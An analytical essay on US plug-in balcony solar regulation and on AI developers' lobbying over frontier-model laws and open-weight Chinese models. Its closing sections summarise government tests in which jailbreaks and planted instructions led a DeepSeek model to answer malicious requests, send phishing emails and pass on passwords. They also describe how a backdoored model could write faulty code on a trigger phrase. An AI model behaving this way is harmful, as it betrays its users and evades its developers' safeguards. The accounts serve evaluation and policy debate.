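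An owner can also create the hazard by plugging in several small kits. Dnistran reports in *America's First UL-Compliant Plug-In Balcony Solar Microinverter Is Here* that the Chinese manufacturer Hoymiles allows up to four of its 360-watt inverters in one home, each in a separate socket. But several sockets often share a circuit, and then the inverters' currents add up.

The risk of a shock from the plug's pins is simpler to address. Unplugging a toaster disconnects it from its only source of power, but a solar panel is itself a source, so in sunlight the bare pins of its plug could shock someone. The inverter can prevent this by cutting its output as soon as it loses the grid. Hoymiles claims that the voltage on its pins falls below 34 volts within a second.

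Ground-fault devices, which American homes need in bathrooms, kitchens and outdoors, compare the current leaving on one wire with the current returning on the other. If less returns, the device cuts the power, because the missing current may be flowing through a person. The standards for these devices assume that current flows only from the socket to an appliance. UL warned that current in the opposite direction could leave them "blind", and a wet balcony is where people most need them. According to *Safety of Plug in Solar* (Schrock, 2026), testimony to Vermont legislators in support of plug-in solar, devices that can handle current in both directions are already on the market. Electric cars that send power back to the grid also need them.

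### What Germany's experience covers

Germany has more than 1.2 million registered kits, and its utilities raised many of the same concerns nearly a decade ago. Brady wrote that a research paper funded by the US Department of Energy found no reported safety incidents among customers who had used the panels as instructed. If every accident had been reported, zero accidents among 1.2 million kits would make an accident rate above about 2.5 per million kits very unlikely.

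That finding is reassuring but limited. It leaves out people who ignored the instructions, for example by plugging several kits into one circuit, and any accidents that nobody reported or traced to a panel. It also concerns customers, so it is less direct evidence about line workers.

The larger problem is the difference in wiring. Nathan Phelps of the solar advocacy group Vote Solar told Hytrek that he knew of no safety problems in Europe at 800 watts, which he converted to 392 watts in the United States. Germany's record therefore supports exemptions for the smallest American kits, but it does not show that a 1,200-watt kit is safe on a shared circuit, because such a kit could overload the wire far more than any legal German kit.

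### A standard that no complete kit has passed

UL 3700 covers how manufacturers build, label and test a kit, and how the owner installs it. A certified kit must limit contact with live parts, protect against overload and stop current from flowing the wrong way. According to Third Act, it will come with a special plug and a matching socket, and will not fit an ordinary socket.

According to the scope published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the standard covers only circuits in which every part, including the socket and breaker, is approved for current in both directions. Many homes would need new parts, and Third Act recommends hiring an electrician to replace the socket and breaker, at a likely cost of $200 to $500. The standard also requires instructions for securing the panels against wind and snow, but it does not cover whether a balcony railing can hold them.

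No complete kit had passed by October 2026, though Boyce had predicted in March that certifications would come within months. In July, Dnistran's article called the Hoymiles inverter UL-certified, but a correction later said that Hoymiles had designed it to meet the standard and UL had not certified it. Third Act warned that a few manufacturers were advertising noncompliant kits as compliant. LAist's *California officially legalizes balcony solar, opening the market to the new technology* (2026) reported that models meeting California's standards should go on sale in mid-2027.

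The wiring code is another obstacle. Utah and Virginia require kits to comply with the National Electrical Code, but Third Act says the current code does not allow a generator on an ordinary household circuit. Third Act wants people to buy these kits, so its advice to wait is more convincing than the same advice from a utility.

UL itself has a stake because it earns money by testing products. It also wrote UL 3700 without first seeking agreement from the wider industry, and Housewright (2026) calls it a "pre-consensus" standard in *UL Solutions Safety Standards for Plug In Solar Systems*. That is a reason to have other engineers review the details, but readers can verify the overload hazard with just the addition above.

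### Utilities, the union and the sellers

Utilities lose sales when households use plug-in panels. Hoymiles estimates that its largest arrangement could generate up to 2,403 kilowatt-hours a year in ideal conditions. At the prices in the earlier examples, if the household used all the power itself, the utility would collect about $240 a year less towards its fixed costs, compared with $600 less from a rooftop household under net metering. If a tenth of its customers bought such a kit, the utility would lose about 2.4 per cent of the money that covers its fixed costs.

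Cora Stryker, co-founder of Bright Saver, a nonprofit that campaigns for plug-in solar, accused people with "self-interested reasons" of "kicking up dust" about safety. The utilities that Brady contacted said only that safety and reliability were their main concerns. Bright Saver sells kits, but without a markup, so it has less to gain than a manufacturer. Georgia's cooperatives also have a weaker profit motive because their customers own them, but they still have lines to pay for.

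The most effective opponent of the balcony solar bill in Illinois was a union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. Lydersen reports in *Balcony solar bill dies in Illinois after union voices opposition* that 139 residents and groups registered support for the bill in the state Senate, while three, including the union, registered opposition. A February amendment would have banned kits above 391 watts until the electrical code covered them, and the code is not due to do so until late 2028. An April amendment would have extended the ban to every kit, and the sponsors gave up on the bill for the session.

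The February version matched the overload hazard closely because it blocked large kits and allowed those comparable to Germany's. The April version would have kept out small kits even if a laboratory had certified them. Supporters suspected that the union feared losing installation work, although its representatives never mentioned jobs in the debate. The union also represents line workers, who would suffer if the shut-off failed, so its members, unlike utility shareholders, have a personal stake in the warning. And if Third Act is right that most certified kits will need an electrician, strict certification would create work for the union's members.

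Senator Rachel Ventura, who sponsored the Illinois bill, told Hytrek that nobody opposed the concept and that she planned to bring it back in the autumn. The same union raised safety concerns in Oregon, where a bill also failed.

### What a connection agreement would add

A certified kit has to switch off in an outage, which addresses the utilities' main objection, and it also addresses the concern about live pins. Overload and ground faults remain a risk unless someone installs the kit on a suitable circuit. Certification does not establish whether the balcony can bear the kit's weight.

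A connection agreement would do little about these remaining hazards. It doesn't make an inverter switch off faster, and approving one does not mean the utility has inspected the household's wiring. The agreement mainly sets the terms on which a household sells power to the grid, but a kit this small rarely produces a surplus, and Maine, Vermont and Virginia exclude the kits from net metering.

Nicholas had a better argument, that Rocky Mountain Power needed to know where the kits were. Crews could use that information, but customers could supply it in a short notice, as Maine requires for larger kits. He also wanted to know whether kits were certified. An application form would catch some that were not, but people who buy uncertified kits are probably the least likely to fill one in. Preventing shops from selling uncertified kits would keep out more of these kits.

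The agreement would also burden small kits more than large systems. If the paperwork cost a hypothetical $200, it would add less than 1 per cent to the price of a $25,000 rooftop system but 29 per cent to the price of a $700 kit.

Rocky Mountain Power weakened its case by not opposing Utah's law, which exempts kits from these agreements. It may have compromised because it had too little support in Utah to demand more, or because it expected certification to take years. But a company that believed crews would be in danger without the agreements would have had good reason to keep asking for them.

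## What AI developers have asked of lawmakers since 2023

AI developers have changed their positions on similar rules, as Rocky Mountain Power did when it accepted in Utah the kind of exemption it later fought in Wyoming. They gave many of their reasons in letters, testimony and company posts, so readers can compare what each one asked for with what the rule would have cost it. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all train frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

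### A licence for the most powerful models

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge for a day, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). A model would have to pass set tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself out of the developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

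The written version was softer. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities that he did not define. An agency can refuse a licence, while registration may only mean telling the government what you are doing. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and not for what models could do at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, would therefore not have needed one.

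Stigler thought industries most want rules like licences, which let the state decide who may enter the market. GeekWire quoted Altman as saying that few companies would ever be able to train frontier models, and that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". When Kennedy asked if he would run the new agency, Altman declined but offered to recommend people who could. He also said he owned no shares in OpenAI. That weakens the idea that he wanted to enrich himself, but the company's investors, including Microsoft, stood to gain from its success.

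Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before a company released a system to 100 million people. Marcus did not run a frontier company, so his support is better evidence for the idea than Altman's. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the subcommittee's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so outsiders like Marcus were rare.

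Two years later Altman testified to a different Senate committee, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that the four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, and called this a notable shift for Altman. According to Fortune (2025), Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI.

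Altman proposed licences at a Senate hearing in 2023, but OpenAI had stopped asking for them by 2025. This counts against the idea that he proposed them to keep competitors out, because OpenAI had many more customers to lose by then and should have wanted licences more. He may have changed his mind, or he may have asked each Senate for something it was likely to grant. The 2023 hearing was about overseeing AI, and the 2025 hearing was about beating China.

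### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that was the first serious attempt in the United States to bind frontier developers. Telecomlive's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* described the bill as covering models that cost more than $100 million to develop or needed a set amount of computing. The final text covered a new model only if it met both conditions, and it set the computing threshold at 10^26 operations (the individual additions and multiplications of training).

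For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the total is about $56 million, so this developer would pass the computing threshold but fall outside the law because it spent less than $100 million. At $1 an hour, it could do 3.6 times as much computing as the threshold before spending $100 million. These are round figures, and real training runs use chips less efficiently, but falling prices would have the same effect. Ball warned that a fixed threshold for computing power covers smaller firms as technology advances. The cost condition avoided that problem by exempting more powerful models as computing became cheaper.

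Developers above the thresholds would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control, called a safety and security protocol, and publish a version of it. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down, a yearly outside audit and protection for whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

In July 2024 Anthropic told lawmakers that it would support the bill if they amended it. It objected mainly to a new state office that would write detailed guidance, and to the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had occurred. In mid-August an Assembly committee removed the office and narrowed the power. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It described the new text as about halfway between the original and the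 version it had asked for.

Anthropic's August letter listed several remaining objections to the amended bill. A state agency could still set binding requirements for auditors, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic also thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and that people could abuse the whistleblower protections. Lansing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company "publicly opposed" SB 1047. That description fits its position on the original bill better than the August letter, which was closer to hesitant support but did not endorse the bill.

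Anthropic had something to gain from the bill. It told Newsom that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans like those the bill required, while some other companies had none. Months earlier, a former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* had said that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. But the amendments Anthropic requested weakened the bill for everyone, including the companies without plans. One benefit Anthropic listed was that developers could share responsibility for harm done with their models, which would have exposed Anthropic itself to lawsuits.

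OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. It told Wiener that it supported federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024) and argued that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI, according to ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill.

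OpenAI's case for federal law was weaker because Congress was unlikely to pass one. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Chris Coons admitted that Congress had failed to pass data privacy rules even though the industry had asked for them. Anthropic also preferred federal action in principle, but told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time. Some objections to SB 1047 came from outside the companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the August amendments had made real improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

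Elon Musk supported the bill when his company xAI was barely a year old and was training a frontier model. If the bill had protected established developers from new competitors, he would probably have been among the first to object.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Opponents who spoke for start-ups had raised the opposite concern, that the law would reach too many companies.

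### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required developers to be open about their safety plans. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

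| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required, with a yearly outside audit | Required and public; no outside audit | Required and public |
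| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

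Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. A year earlier it had told him that a good law needed three things: openness about safety practices, incentives that make those practices effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. It had warned that openness alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further, because it requires large developers to follow the plan they publish and penalizes false statements, but it does not require the plan to be good. It therefore left out most of Anthropic's second condition. Anthropic may have thought that a weak law was better than none, and the law required little new of the company because it already published a plan.

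Other companies also became more supportive as the duties shrank. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal safety testing or to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and Meta welcomed it as a step in the right direction. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised its treatment of start-ups, but complained that it encouraged every state to write its own rules and that start-ups could not afford to follow them.

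In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the RAISE Act as too broad and said that it might harm smaller companies. Bores answered that he had written it to exclude them. The version the legislature first passed applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, which supports Bores's answer. The original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version.

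### Federal law in place of state law

In 2025 the companies' main dispute was over pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI and Google each told the White House in March that federal policy on frontier models should override the states' rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban as far too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

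A few days later Anthropic published its own proposal for such a standard. It suggested exempting companies with annual revenue below about $100 million or research spending below about $1 billion, and asked lawmakers to review these figures as the industry changed.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in November 2025 with an amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft executive order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* reported Senator Brian Schatz's promise that Democrats would block the defence bill if it contained the amendment. Congress passed the bill without it. In December, President Trump signed the order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome. But an executive order cannot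 repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

A national law that pre-empted state rules and set its own safety duties would replace fifty sets of rules with one, which would save companies money without necessarily making anyone less safe. The ten-year ban contained no such duties, so for frontier developers it would have replaced a few state rules with nothing. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because start-ups fall below their thresholds. It is stronger against state laws on narrower subjects such as hiring software, which can apply to much smaller firms.

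By October 2026 Anthropic was asking Congress for more than transparency. Lansing, citing Politico, reported that the company's representatives had been quietly promoting a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". The number, which startled Lansing, already appears in SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident.

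A power to block a release is closer to the licence Altman proposed in 2023 than to anything in SB 53. It is also consistent with Anthropic's letter to Newsom, sent 26 months before the draft, in which the company predicted that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Whether the power would protect incumbents depends on which developers it covered and who decided that a risk was imminent. A regulator could use it against any developer, including the one that proposed it.

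Anthropic described this advocacy in the filing for its stock market listing, also in October 2026. It warned investors that the rules it sought "would apply to us", could delay its products and could slow its growth. The company has also asked for standards on using AI to speed up AI research, which are part of the later proposals for developers to slow down together. Lansing gave the filing weight because companies must tell investors the truth. But securities law punishes companies far more for omitting risks than for listing unlikely ones, so the warning shows that these effects are possible but is weak evidence of how large Anthropic expects them to be.

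### Lobbying and election spending

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* cites a count in which the number of AI lobbyists in the United States rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of the 2023 total. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a commentary critical of the industry, reported that IBM had about ten full-time AI lobbyists and Meta had thirty lobbyists.

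Andreessen Horowitz announced in December 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewed expert said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The PAC said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation was not OpenAI's official position, though it was still relevant to the company. Meta set up its own super PACs and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026.

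Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with immigration enforcement contracts, and did not mention the RAISE Act. One of the super PAC's donors was a co-founder of Palantir. Like the ice-cream truck advertisement in Arizona, these were meant to persuade voters who might not have cared about the sponsors' actual complaint. The donors to Leading the Future were publicly identified, unlike Arizona Public Service.

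In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which also had other donors. The group supports AI safety rules and opposes pre-emption without a strong federal standard. A super PAC linked to it spent $450,000 supporting Bores, and another backed Republicans. At that point Leading the Future and Meta had together committed about $190 million.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is weak evidence that the company sincerely fears its own technology, because a company that expected safety laws to hurt its competitors might also spend that much to get them passed. The gift is better evidence that Anthropic wants the laws. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports that some companies praise regulation in public and resist it in private, and such a company would be unlikely to fund the election of the person who wrote the rules.

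### Three studies of industry influence

The interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* took place in January and February 2024, before SB 1047 became prominent. Kevin Wei, its first author, conducted 17 of them with people from government, universities and advocacy groups, and excluded anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. He showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

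| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Only three of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned companies using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet made enough money to worry about protecting their markets. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal referrals, so the counts reflect which worries were common among policy specialists, not how often companies did the things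 they worried about. The first expert's reason is also weaker now, because frontier developers have a great deal of revenue to protect.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research as an argument against safety law. They analysed six technologies and practices, including encryption, open-source releases and testing models for dangerous abilities, and asked how each could help a company avoid existing rules or influence future ones. They do not count how often companies do this or claim that the safety measures are ineffective.

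Yew and Judge's most relevant case is model testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready. They also tell governments that the science of testing is too new for detailed laws. If governments accept both arguments, the companies' own promises are the only rules left. Yew and Judge cite OpenAI, which told the US government in 2023 that such tests were "nascent", and Anthropic's letter to Newsom.

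Anthropic wrote that the newness of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but it did so in a list of SB 1047's benefits, and its next sentence said that lawmakers should push companies to invest in the science. Companies can use a young science as an excuse for having no law, as Yew and Judge fear, but here Anthropic used it to support a bill that required a safety plan and let each company decide what to put in it.

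In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to "playing victim", and looked for the industry's use of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

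The 100 articles contained 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about "red tape" in 15. Appeals to the national interest were also common. OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce made these arguments against SB 1047.

The total of 249 is much less reliable. Before their discussions, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had agreed on none for 35. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 forum articles but only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their three periods also miss August and September 2024, when the fight over SB 1047 was at its height. Their 27 mechanisms do not include asking for a stricter rule to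 burden a competitor, so the study was unlikely to find much evidence of it.

### Whom the laws bind

Critics of safety laws, including investors in start-ups, say that large developers want them as a barrier to entry. SB 53 gives this claim little support. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to publish a full safety plan, though those that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish basic information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all far above that revenue threshold. Computing is a much higher barrier than the law. If the law cost a developer just above the threshold $3 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.6 per cent of its revenue and 0.3 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

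The change from training cost to revenue also helped new companies with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. Such a company would have been subject to all of SB 1047 once it trained a large enough model, but under SB 53 it has only the lighter duties until its revenue grows. This is good for competition, but the company's model could be just as dangerous as an established firm's.

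The charge that safety rules protect established firms is stronger against a licence or a power to block releases than against a duty to publish a safety plan. Publishing a plan costs every firm a similar amount, but an agency that can refuse permission may also delay a newcomer for months while an incumbent's earlier models stay on sale. Established companies also usually know the regulator better. That risk is a reason to include clear tests and short deadlines in any such law, but it does not justify releasing a dangerous model.

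The opposite charge is that the industry mainly tries to avoid rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 hard, even though it covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. This charge fits the record better. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all resisted SB 1047, which had the strongest duties, and OpenAI and Meta accepted SB 53, which dropped those duties. The support for pre-emption and most of the known election money also pushed towards fewer rules for the companies concerned.

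Not every objection to SB 1047 was necessarily a pretext. Legislators with no frontier model to sell also disliked the bill, and a badly designed rule can do harm. It helps to distinguish companies that propose a replacement for a provision they oppose from companies that only ask another government to act. In 2024 Anthropic proposed amendments. By its own estimate, lawmakers adopted about half of them, but the amended bill still exposed the company to lawsuits. OpenAI asked for a federal law that did not exist, and the following spring its chief executive warned the Senate about regulation that might slow the industry down.

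## Security arguments against open-weight and Chinese models

The dispute over open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, is the dispute over AI rules that most resembles the fight over rooftop solar. A company can download such a model and run it on its own or rented computers instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic for each request, much as a household with panels buys less power from its utility. Frontier developers and US officials have warned that these models are dangerous. They argue that users can remove the safeguards once the weights are public, that a Chinese model may serve the Chinese state, and that Chinese developers copy American models by training on those models' answers.

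The comparison between inverters and open-weight models is imperfect because a manufacturer can update a faulty inverter after installation, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A company that sells access to a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters what customers ask, and can suspend their accounts. As Ball warned, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around these safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, says in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this applies to open-weight models in general, however well their safeguards do in tests. It therefore applies as much to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as to Chinese open-weight models.

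Supporters of open weights accept this but disagree with their critics about how much danger it adds. In July 2024 another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, considered how much open models add to the harm that people could already do with closed models and other technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and recommended that the government collect more. CAISI's tests have since provided some of that evidence.

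The added danger depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. If the lag is six months, anyone can do in July, without safeguards, what only the best closed models could do in January. CAISI estimates the lag with a method from school exams, which treats models as students and tasks as questions:

*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))*

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800 for ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, the DeepSeek model would succeed half the time and the OpenAI model 93 per cent of the time.

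| Chinese open-weight model | Date | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Tested April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | Released June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | Released June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI (2026) committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public, so its estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

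The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model soon became the main subject of the dispute. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 tests built on real flaws in the Chrome browser's software, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

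K3 is therefore much weaker than the best closed models, but the averages understate what an attacker could do with it. K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. If that rate is right, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be below 1 per cent or above 40. The testers had also switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

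Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found signs that the lag behind closed models is shrinking on some long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one demanding test. Closed models first solved parts of it early in 2026, and K3 followed within months.

Whether a lag of a few months is enough depends on how fast defenders can use it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft and signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that attackers might benefit more, because a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly,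 while a defence would take years even if all went well. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a company can often repair a flaw before attackers find it, and Amodei's is stronger for biology, though both sides are mostly predicting.

When officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models, Amodei argued that it would do little about these risks because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" and denied that Anthropic had ever asked for one. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and control risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such a rule would cover American and Chinese open-weight models equally.

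Testing could still weigh more heavily on open models. If testers check whether safeguards survive modification, an open-weight model might fail where a closed model with the same abilities passes. Under Hawaii's inverter standard, solar households could connect by buying equipment that solved the problem. Open-weight developers have no equivalent yet, although Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods that might provide one. If the danger is real, the heavier burden is justified, but regulators would need evidence of the level of ability at which the danger begins. An American test would also not stop a release in China, and Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work.

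### Models that may serve a foreign state

DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. In proposals for a national AI plan sent to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. OpenAI warned that Chinese law obliged DeepSeek to hand over user data, and that the Communist Party could force the company to manipulate its models to cause harm.

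OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's system of sorting countries into tiers for access to American AI technology. It suggested that data centres in top-tier countries, which would include US allies, might have to ban Chinese equipment, along with Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". OpenAI wrote that any government controls on model weights should favour American models over Chinese ones.

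The privacy warning applies to DeepSeek's own online service, which receives whatever its users type, but not to a downloaded copy, which sends nothing to DeepSeek unless the operator connects it. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant the service, the downloadable models or both. A ban in data centres in allied countries would mostly affect downloaded copies, where the privacy risk is smallest.

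The warning about manipulation is harder to dismiss. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a rare phrase, and then, for example, to write faulty code. The model would do this wherever it ran, and ordinary tests might never include the phrase. OpenAI described this as a possibility and gave no example. Still, the hazard depends on who trained the model, so a rule based on the country of origin makes sense for a power station or a weapons system, though less so for a firm that uses a model to summarise meetings.

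OpenAI was open about its commercial aims in the same document, which asked for policies to expand the "market share" of American AI in allied countries, federal pre-emption of state laws and the right to train on copyrighted work. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI and Meta were both citing DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of it. DeepSeek is therefore a poor explanation for those requests, but the earlier lobbying has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

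CAISI tested that six months later, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It published the results in September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also gave models routine office work in a simulation and planted malicious instructions for them to come across. The DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow these instructions, and sometimes sent phishing emails or passed on passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American ones.

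These differences are large enough to matter to a business choosing a customer service model. They are weaker evidence that the models serve the Chinese state, because a model that follows instructions hidden in an email will follow anyone's, including those of criminals attacking Chinese companies. Only the finding about political claims suggests a link to the Chinese government, and CAISI's key results do not include a deliberate back door.

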